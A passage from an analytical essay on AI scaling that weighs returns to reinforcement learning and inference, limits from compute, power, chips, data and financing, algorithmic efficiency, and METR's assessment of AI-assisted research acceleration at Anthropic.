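where u and v are constants for a given model and test. With invented values of 2.3 for u and 0.5 for v, pass@k is 10% for one attempt, 79% for a hundred and 98% for ten thousand. The second hundredfold increase buys far less than the first. These gains are also useful only if something can pick out the right answer, such as a unit test or a proof checker. Without one, a developer has to rely on a vote among the answers or a learned score.

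A developer pays for training once and spreads the expense over every user, but pays for longer answers each time someone asks a question. If a model writes 30 times as many tokens, each answer costs about 30 times as much, no matter how many customers there are.

### Ord's case for poor returns

In OpenAI's o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the AIME score only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase doubled the odds of a correct answer, while a tenfold increase in the compute used for answering quadrupled them. At these rates, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, but only 100 times as much for answering. A later chart that includes o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a roughly 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

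Ord then compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute. Two published estimates suggest that matching such a step by increasing only the compute used for answering would take about a thousandfold increase. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so its compute would have to grow a millionfold.

At first, developers could scale up reinforcement learning with little effect on total training compute, because they had used so little for it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If the share is 1%, total training compute is 1.01 times the pretraining amount. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total to 1.1 times that amount, and a second raises it to 2 times. A third raises it to 11 times, which is 5.5 times the previous total.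 Each later tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning had reached parity with pretraining in July 2025, with Grok 4. In October 2025, Ord expected that other leading developers could make perhaps one more tenfold increase before further gains required much more total compute.

The cost argument holds whatever the slope is, because a small budget item can grow quickly only until it becomes a large one. The millionfold figure is much less reliable. Epoch AI (2026) objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts whose axes have no numbers. It adds that slopes depend on the algorithm. In Khatri's experiments, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek had used. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would cut the increase from millionfold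 to thousandfold.

Capability has also kept rising since Ord wrote. Epoch's index shows no slowdown up to September 2026, although it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of other improvements.

### How much came from longer answers

Ord's second argument is that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make use of longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. He estimated how well the reasoning model would do with answers as short as the base model's, and attributed the rest of its gain to longer answers.

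| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This split comes from one pair of first-generation reasoning models, and the pairing is a guess. It also understates what training contributed, since the base model couldn't have made good use of answers up to 30 times as long. Training and longer answers work together, so the percentage assigned to each depends partly on how they are counted. Users still get most of the improvement only by paying for the extra tokens.

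Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that rising bills have two possible causes. Models may be using more compute on the same task, or they may be doing bigger tasks, which also cost more when people do them. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $5. If a later model does an eight-hour task for $40, the bill has risen eightfold, but the model still costs 5% of what the person would. If the eight-hour task costs $400 instead, the model's cost has risen to 50% of the person's, and people will soon be cheaper if the trend continues.

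Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from raising a model's cost as a share of the human cost. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing bigger tasks at a similar share of the human cost, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show which case applies. One reader suggested checking whether the cost of METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does. If it does, models are getting more expensive relative to people, as Ord fears.

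Even then, the high price may not last. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, through smaller models, shorter reasoning and better chips. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about 5 a year. Epoch cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in other work.

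Even as prices fall, anyone who wants the most capable system available still has to pay for its long answers. For everyone else, a result that is expensive one year can be affordable a year or two later. Ord's concern therefore applies mainly to frontier systems.

### A new curve for each model and set of tasks

Khatri's formula describes one model trained on one set of problems, so the ceiling it gives is not a limit on reinforcement learning in general. The ceiling was 0.61 for the standard recipe and 0.71 for the larger model. In the chess experiments, better pretraining also raised the level that each model reached after the same reinforcement learning.

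OpenAI's results look like more than one S-shaped curve. Khatri's standard run made most of its gain within a tenfold increase in compute, while OpenAI's scores kept rising over a ten-thousandfold increase that spanned two models. A broad mix of tasks might stretch a single curve that far, or OpenAI may have moved to new curves as it changed models and training problems. Outsiders can't tell which because OpenAI hasn't published the details.

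A training run that levels off is therefore weak evidence that the field is reaching a plateau, since a sum or product of S-curves can keep rising after the first ones flatten. Epoch notes that much of the effort since o3 has gone into applying reinforcement learning to areas beyond mathematics and coding. But starting a new curve with a stronger base model takes more pretraining compute, and starting one in a new area takes thousands of problems with checks that a model can't easily cheat.

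## Inputs that could run short

Developers have kept progress steady by multiplying their training compute every year, along with the money, chips, electricity and data that go with it. A shortage of any of these could slow progress even if each multiplication of compute still brought the same gain.

### Training compute

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The largest run Epoch knows of is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

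A year later, Epoch still listed no larger run, although fivefold growth would have produced one of 2.5×10^27. Secrecy may explain this, since Epoch has little data on closed models released after early 2025. Developers may also have used their new chips for other work, such as running experiments and answering users. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether single training runs are still growing at the old rate.

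OpenAI's computing capacity grew roughly fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which converts the company's disclosed data-centre capacity into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than that because they started from a small share, and together they still had only 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of that year.

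AI companies can't increase their compute faster than the world's total grows for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together hold 20% of the world's compute quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, and within five years they use about 80% of it. The world's total may grow more slowly than threefold a year. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the world's total stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the two companies would reach 80% in three years.

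From then on, leading developers could grow only about as fast as the world's chip supply. Epoch estimates that fourfold growth would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of current world output. Epoch thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

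The world's stock of computing power would keep growing even if annual spending on it stayed flat, though more slowly. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year, spending then stays flat, and a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, as it has historically. If companies retire no chips, the stock grows 1.9-fold in the next year, 1.6-fold in the second, and 1.5-fold in the third.

### Spending and revenue

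Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the construction. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that the four made more than $210 billion of capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year, and planned $720–740 billion for the full year. Epoch AI found that capital spending at these four and Oracle grew about 70% a year from 2023 to early 2026, while their cash from operations grew only about 23% a year. On those trends, capital spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026.

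Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45 billion more in one quarter than their operations brought in. A year earlier, they had $36 billion left over. Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion, too small to offset the others' deficit. According to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026), Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of its market value in one day, after reporting slower growth in advertising sales and keeping its plan to spend up to $205 billion in 2026.

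A company that spends more than it takes in can still borrow, sell shares or draw on reserves. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The article also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave a cash deficit of about $163 billion.

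Lenders have also been willing to finance AI developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of that for chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the deployment, promised to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of the chip debt. The rest, which has no guarantee, pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the largest guaranteed portion. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

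That seems right for the next year or two, but the lenders haven't yet been through a bad year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in the five months to May 2026. The guarantees also come from suppliers whose sales depend on continued building, so a disappointment at one developer could make both lenders and guarantors more cautious. Money could then become scarce within months, much faster than a power plant shortage would develop.

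### Epoch's study of scaling to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could physically keep growing fourfold a year through 2030, and concluded that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then. Starting from Grok 4, training runs would reach that size in spring 2029 if compute grew fivefold a year, in late 2029 if it grew fourfold, and at the end of 2030 if it grew threefold.

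| Constraint | Supply Epoch expected by 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the minimum time each training step takes, however many chips the model runs on. A larger model needs more steps in sequence, and processing more text per step reduces the number of steps only up to a point. This limit allows much larger training runs than the others do.

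Epoch's conclusion holds for its central estimates but not for its low estimates for power, chips and data, which all fall short of 2×10^29. Epoch also left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a follow-up that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch, again argued that scaling was likely to continue through 2030.

### Electricity and sites

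Epoch expected power to run short first. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B using 27 megawatts of power, and a run of 2×10^29 FLOP takes 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would require about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

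The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so the difficulty is bringing several gigawatts to a few sites in time. Developers' plans have moved faster than the 2024 study assumed. Its central estimate was that the best-resourced American AI company could use about 8 gigawatts for a training run by 2030. OpenAI now forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in total in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, but it would spread that capacity over many sites, some of them abroad, and couldn't use all of it for one training run.

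Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest single AI data center has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. xAI's Colossus 2 reached about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in mid-2026, and Epoch expects no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to trend around the end of that year. Meta's Hyperion, due in January 2028, would have 3.7 million, so growth between the two sites would average only 2.2-fold a year. Developers could train one model across several campuses, but few do so today, and none at the largest scale.

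Sites that have a large grid connection, permits and equipment are scarce. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. When Amazon tried to draw 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its data centre in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that it would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs. Local opposition is also growing. In November 2026, US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Constantin reports.

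Companies can build their own gas or solar plants, which Epoch thinks takes three to five years after deciding to. It expects the power infrastructure for a training run in 2030 to cost about 40% as much as the chips. A company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power too, so a power shortage is more likely to delay a training run than to prevent it.

### Chips and memory

In 2024 the bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Epoch's central estimate was that manufacturers could still supply 100 million H100 equivalents for training by 2030. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in the second half of 2027, although a single training run could use only a fraction of those chips.

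Buyers already want more chips than manufacturers can make. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and in November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand as outstripping supply. Output is rising in response, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

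Better memory and faster links between chips can partly substitute for more processors. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These improvements help reinforcement learning more than pretraining, because reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to generate answers.

### Text and training tasks

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that sometime between 2026 and 2032, developers will train models on about as much text as people have ever made public. The date comes slightly earlier if developers use more text per parameter than is optimal for training.

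At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute. By a rough calculation, a pretraining run of 5×10^26 FLOP needs about 41 trillion tokens, and one of 2×10^29 needs about 820 trillion. In a 2024 study, Epoch estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030, and that images, video and audio might triple the usable data. The larger run would therefore need much of the available data, including a lot of poor quality.

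Developers can repeat good text a few times with little harm to model performance, so four passes would cut the need for new text to roughly a quarter. Villalobos and colleagues also list synthetic data, learning from fields with plentiful data, and methods that learn more from each token as ways to ease the shortage. If none of these works well enough, pretraining would reach the higher floor described earlier, where a larger model can no longer make up for missing text.

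Reinforcement learning needs tasks instead of text, and a model uses them up as it improves, because it learns nothing from a problem it always solves. At a success rate of 50%, nearly every group of 16 answers to a problem contains both right and wrong ones. At 99%, only 15% of groups do, and at 99.9%, fewer than 2%. Developers then need harder tasks, which take longer to write and check. METR has timed people on only a few of its longest tasks, which suggests how much work such tasks take.

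Models can write new tasks, and other models can grade the answers against a rubric, but this grading brings back some of the errors of learned scores. The leading developers don't publish the size of their task collections, so any date for a shortage would be a guess.

### Doing more with the same compute

Estimates of how much algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result range from about threefold to tens of times a year. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate a 3.5-fold reduction, but their 95% interval of about 2 to 37 covers most of that range.

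They calculate it as whatever growth in METR's time horizon compute can't explain:

ln a = (ln h)/s - ln c

Here a is the yearly growth factor of algorithmic efficiency, h that of the time horizon, and c that of training compute. The exponent s measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when the methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

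The formula's result is sensitive to its inputs. If compute grows fivefold a year and the horizon grows 3.6-fold, METR's rate since 2019, the efficiency gain is about 3.4-fold a year. If the horizon grows 17-fold a year, METR's rate since 2024, the gain is about 100-fold. Most of that increase probably comes from reinforcement learning and longer answers, which appear as efficiency in the formula because they aren't training compute in the old sense. Lowering s from 0.454 to 0.35 would raise the first result from 3.4-fold to about 8-fold.

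Estimates also differ because researchers hold different results fixed. A measure based on pretraining loss misses improvements made in later stages of training, while one based on test scores includes them, along with any gains from training aimed at the tests. Some methods save proportionally more compute at larger scale, so one that halves the compute for a small model might cut it eightfold for a large one. Epoch AI reports that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, but that drop reflects cheaper chips and smaller models as well as better algorithms.

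Finding better algorithms takes compute too, because researchers have to test their ideas, and an idea that helps a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If the remaining improvements get harder to find, researchers will need more experiments every year to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

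### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues turn this into a model of the time horizon. Their first equation is

h = F(A·C)

where h is now the horizon itself, C is training compute and A is the algorithmic multiplier. A developer who doubles A gets the same horizon as one who doubles C. The second equation describes research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1-β)·E^λ

E is the compute researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of efficiency, A, settles within months at λ/β times that of E. An estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is 0.95, at which fourfold growth in E sustains 3.7-fold growth in A. If E stopped growing, A would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

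The model also assumes that training and experiments each take a constant share of compute. Combining the equations then gives

growth rate of horizon = s(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

If s is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the rate of fourfold growth gives twofold growth.

To check that s is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each developed with nearly the same methods throughout. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after a correction for models whose balance of size and training text was not optimal. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

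Suppose efficiency has been growing 3.5-fold a year and the time horizon has been doubling every four months, and compute growth then falls from fivefold to twofold a year.

| | Compute per year | Efficiency per year | Both together | Speed of progress | Horizon growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 5× | 3.5× | 17.5× | 100% | 512× |
| After, efficiency independent of compute | 2× | 3.5× | 7× | 68% | 70× |
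| After, efficiency dependent on compute | 2× | 1.7× | 3.4× | 43% | 15× |

The slowdown in compute growth makes AI progress 32% slower if efficiency gains continue regardless of compute. If those gains depend fully on compute, progress is 57% slower, whether efficiency had been growing threefold or 30-fold a year. The disputed size of the gains therefore matters only if they are independent of compute, in which case 30-fold yearly growth would reduce the slowdown in progress to 18%.

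Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Later milestones are delayed further because more of the doublings leading to them happen after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, a milestone four doublings into the slow period arrives 28 months late, and one eight doublings in arrives 56 months late.

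If returns to compute also shrink with scale, as the flattening in the two model families suggests they might, a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes less difference, since halving compute growth then slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts a milder slowdown, with compute limits slowing horizon growth "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

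Progress since 2025 casts doubt on the forecast's dates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If horizons doubled every 131 days, they would reach one month around June 2027, and even if they doubled every 196 days, they would get there in early 2028. That milestone could therefore come before the projected slowdown begins.

The growth in horizons since 2024 also conflicts with the model's central claim that horizons grow in proportion to compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, much as before, but METR estimates that horizons have grown far faster since 2024 than their long-run rate. Something other than total compute must have sped up progress. If it was the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning from a very small base, horizon growth could slow again even while compute keeps multiplying.

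Whitfill and colleagues also assume that research labour never limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a large acceleration from AI systems that do research. They say their forecast holds only until such an acceleration begins.

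## AI-assisted research as a source of acceleration

AI systems already write much of the code that goes into their successors. If better systems speed up research, and faster research produces better systems, capability could grow superexponentially. That happens only if the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

### The feedback model

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its usual form, algorithmic efficiency A grows at the rate

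g = c·R^λ·A^(-β)

R is research effort, c is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues used the same equation to model a compute slowdown, with experiment compute in place of R.

If R stays constant, growth slows as A rises. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research.

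AI changes the outcome if it adds to the research effort, R. Suppose R rises in proportion to efficiency, A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ - β), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β - λ) times as long as the one before. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. The table gives the length of each doubling in months if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

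| Doubling | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 12 | 13.8 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 12 | 15.8 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 12 | 20.9 |
| 10th | 3.4 | 12 | 41.8 |

When β is 0.4, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years, so some limit would have to stop the acceleration before then. But after two doublings, the fastest and slowest cases differ by less than four months, and METR's and Epoch's measurements are too imprecise to distinguish them that early.

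Research effort may rise by a larger or smaller percentage than efficiency does, so Cunningham and colleagues split the loop into three steps: better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. Each of the first two steps has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these two elasticities and λ/β.

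If the strength is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning progress would keep speeding up even if the developer added no staff or chips. In this model, full automation of research doesn't guarantee this, because improvements could get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. This conflicts with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

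A weaker loop can still speed up progress a great deal while staff and compute keep growing. In the simplest version of the model, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 - s), so a strength of 0.5 doubles it and a strength of 0.8 multiplies it by five. In both cases, growth settles into a faster exponential. During the transition, a chart of capability would curve upwards much as it would at the start of a runaway acceleration, so a measured speed-up isn't enough to show that the loop has become self-sustaining.

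### How the loop can break

AI assistants can speed up researchers, but not the chips that run their experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is the source of a rough formula that others have since adopted, in which the speed of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast the staff effectively work. If its compute stayed the same, a developer would need to make its researchers work about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of progress.

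This can be enough to stop the feedback loop from accelerating progress. If research effort R combines labour and compute in these proportions, and AI adds only labour, the effective λ in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.33. That is below 0.4, so progress in the table's accelerating column would slow down instead, and the tenth doubling would take about 19 months rather than three. If every idea needed a fixed amount of compute, the acceleration would stop sooner, because extra researchers would soon have no compute for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiment compute was inconclusive.

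Experiment compute is growing too. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that tripling compute in a year multiplies research input by about 1.6 under the same formula, without any help from AI. More capable models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips, so the loop is partly economic. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this already happens within AI companies, but expect loops through the wider economy to be slower.

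AI may also improve only some of the algorithms that go into a model. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls by 45%, a gain of 1.8-fold. Even if that part needed no compute, the gain would only be twofold until the other part improved. Some components are also close to a natural limit. For example, low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency can only become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls, so AI-assisted research could itself produce an S-curve.

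### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on unusually direct evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

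METR measured the pace of progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

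A ratio of two slopes is meaningful on such an index, unlike percentage growth, but it still depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The result also depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in the technical document for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. The AI newsletter thezvi points out that the released models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after.

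METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. A year is also too short to test the constraints on power and spending that could slow compute growth later.

Outsiders can't check much of this work. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's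 conclusions. The missing evidence includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's finding about the next 12 months largely on trust.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If that is right, without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplies that pace by about 1.6.

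In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's share is below half. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute also speeds up progress. With the exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, and compute rising in step with labour, the researchers' extra productivity would explain 55% of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI, or about 44% of the total. The argument is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments use a separate budget. Part of the disagreement is over whether to credit AI with compute that the company bought because AI had made it more useful. The distinction matters for forecasting because the compute part of the speed-up ends if the company can't keep adding chips.

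Code output gives another way to estimate the effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Eight times the code then makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive, the square root of eight.

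AI-written code may be longer than human code that does the same job. Kwa gets a range of about 1.8 to 2.1 after adjusting for this and for AI helping less with the most important code. His own overall estimate is around 2.5, though others at METR dispute it. Under Redwood's formula, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive make progress 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the 1.6 implied by METR's estimate, although Kwa used figures from the spring and METR's describe the autumn.

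His calculation is also evidence against one possible bottleneck. If coding and the rest of a researcher's work were useful only in fixed proportions, faster coding could at most double code output, because the other half of the job would limit the pace. An eightfold increase rules that out, unless much of the new code has little value. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck in experiments.

Employees report much larger effects. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them 12 times as productive. If that were accurate, progress would be almost four times as fast under Redwood's formula, even with no extra compute. METR gave the polls very little weight. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff have far more practice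 with AI, so their error may be smaller, but how much faster people feel they work is still a poor measure of a whole company's progress.

### Anthropic's own judgements

Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up from AI rose quickly during 2026. In April it wrote that the speed-up was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected in particular to a survey of model use, whose small sample and framing made it weak evidence of risk.

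In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, says the company was less confident in that rating than before, partly because models had saturated its best task-based tests. In September, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the speedup to be at least 1.5 times.

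METR then compared the public August report with a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

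Anthropic's "not yet twice" and METR's "about twice" are closer than they look because they use different baselines. Anthropic's August statement compares its research with what it would achieve without AI, while METR's headline figure compares current progress with past progress. On METR's numbers, AI's own contribution in October was still less than a doubling. But the difference matters because of Anthropic's thresholds, and thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as concluding that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

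### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that AI progress would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents launched. At Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point would multiply research productivity by 3.3 each year, and a 15% gain would multiply it by seven.

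By this calculation, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. In the simple model, a loop that strong would eventually make progress about 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, so METR's measured doubling is consistent with a loop too weak to sustain itself. Engineers tend to exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the 9% figure too high, but Cunningham and colleagues also find that the figure has been rising, which would make the estimate too low.

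The size of diminishing returns is harder to establish. Cunningham and colleagues propose to estimate λ/β by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Published estimates of efficiency growth include threefold and tenfold a year, which give λ/β values of 1.0 and 2.1 if research effort has tripled each year. Part of this uncertainty cancels, because faster efficiency growth would also mean that each doubling of efficiency had added fewer points to the index. The remaining uncertainty could still move the threshold substantially.

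Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, published a much more sceptical estimate in September. He expects rapid progress and some autonomous self-improvement, but calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Naam grants that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that better data could change his answer.

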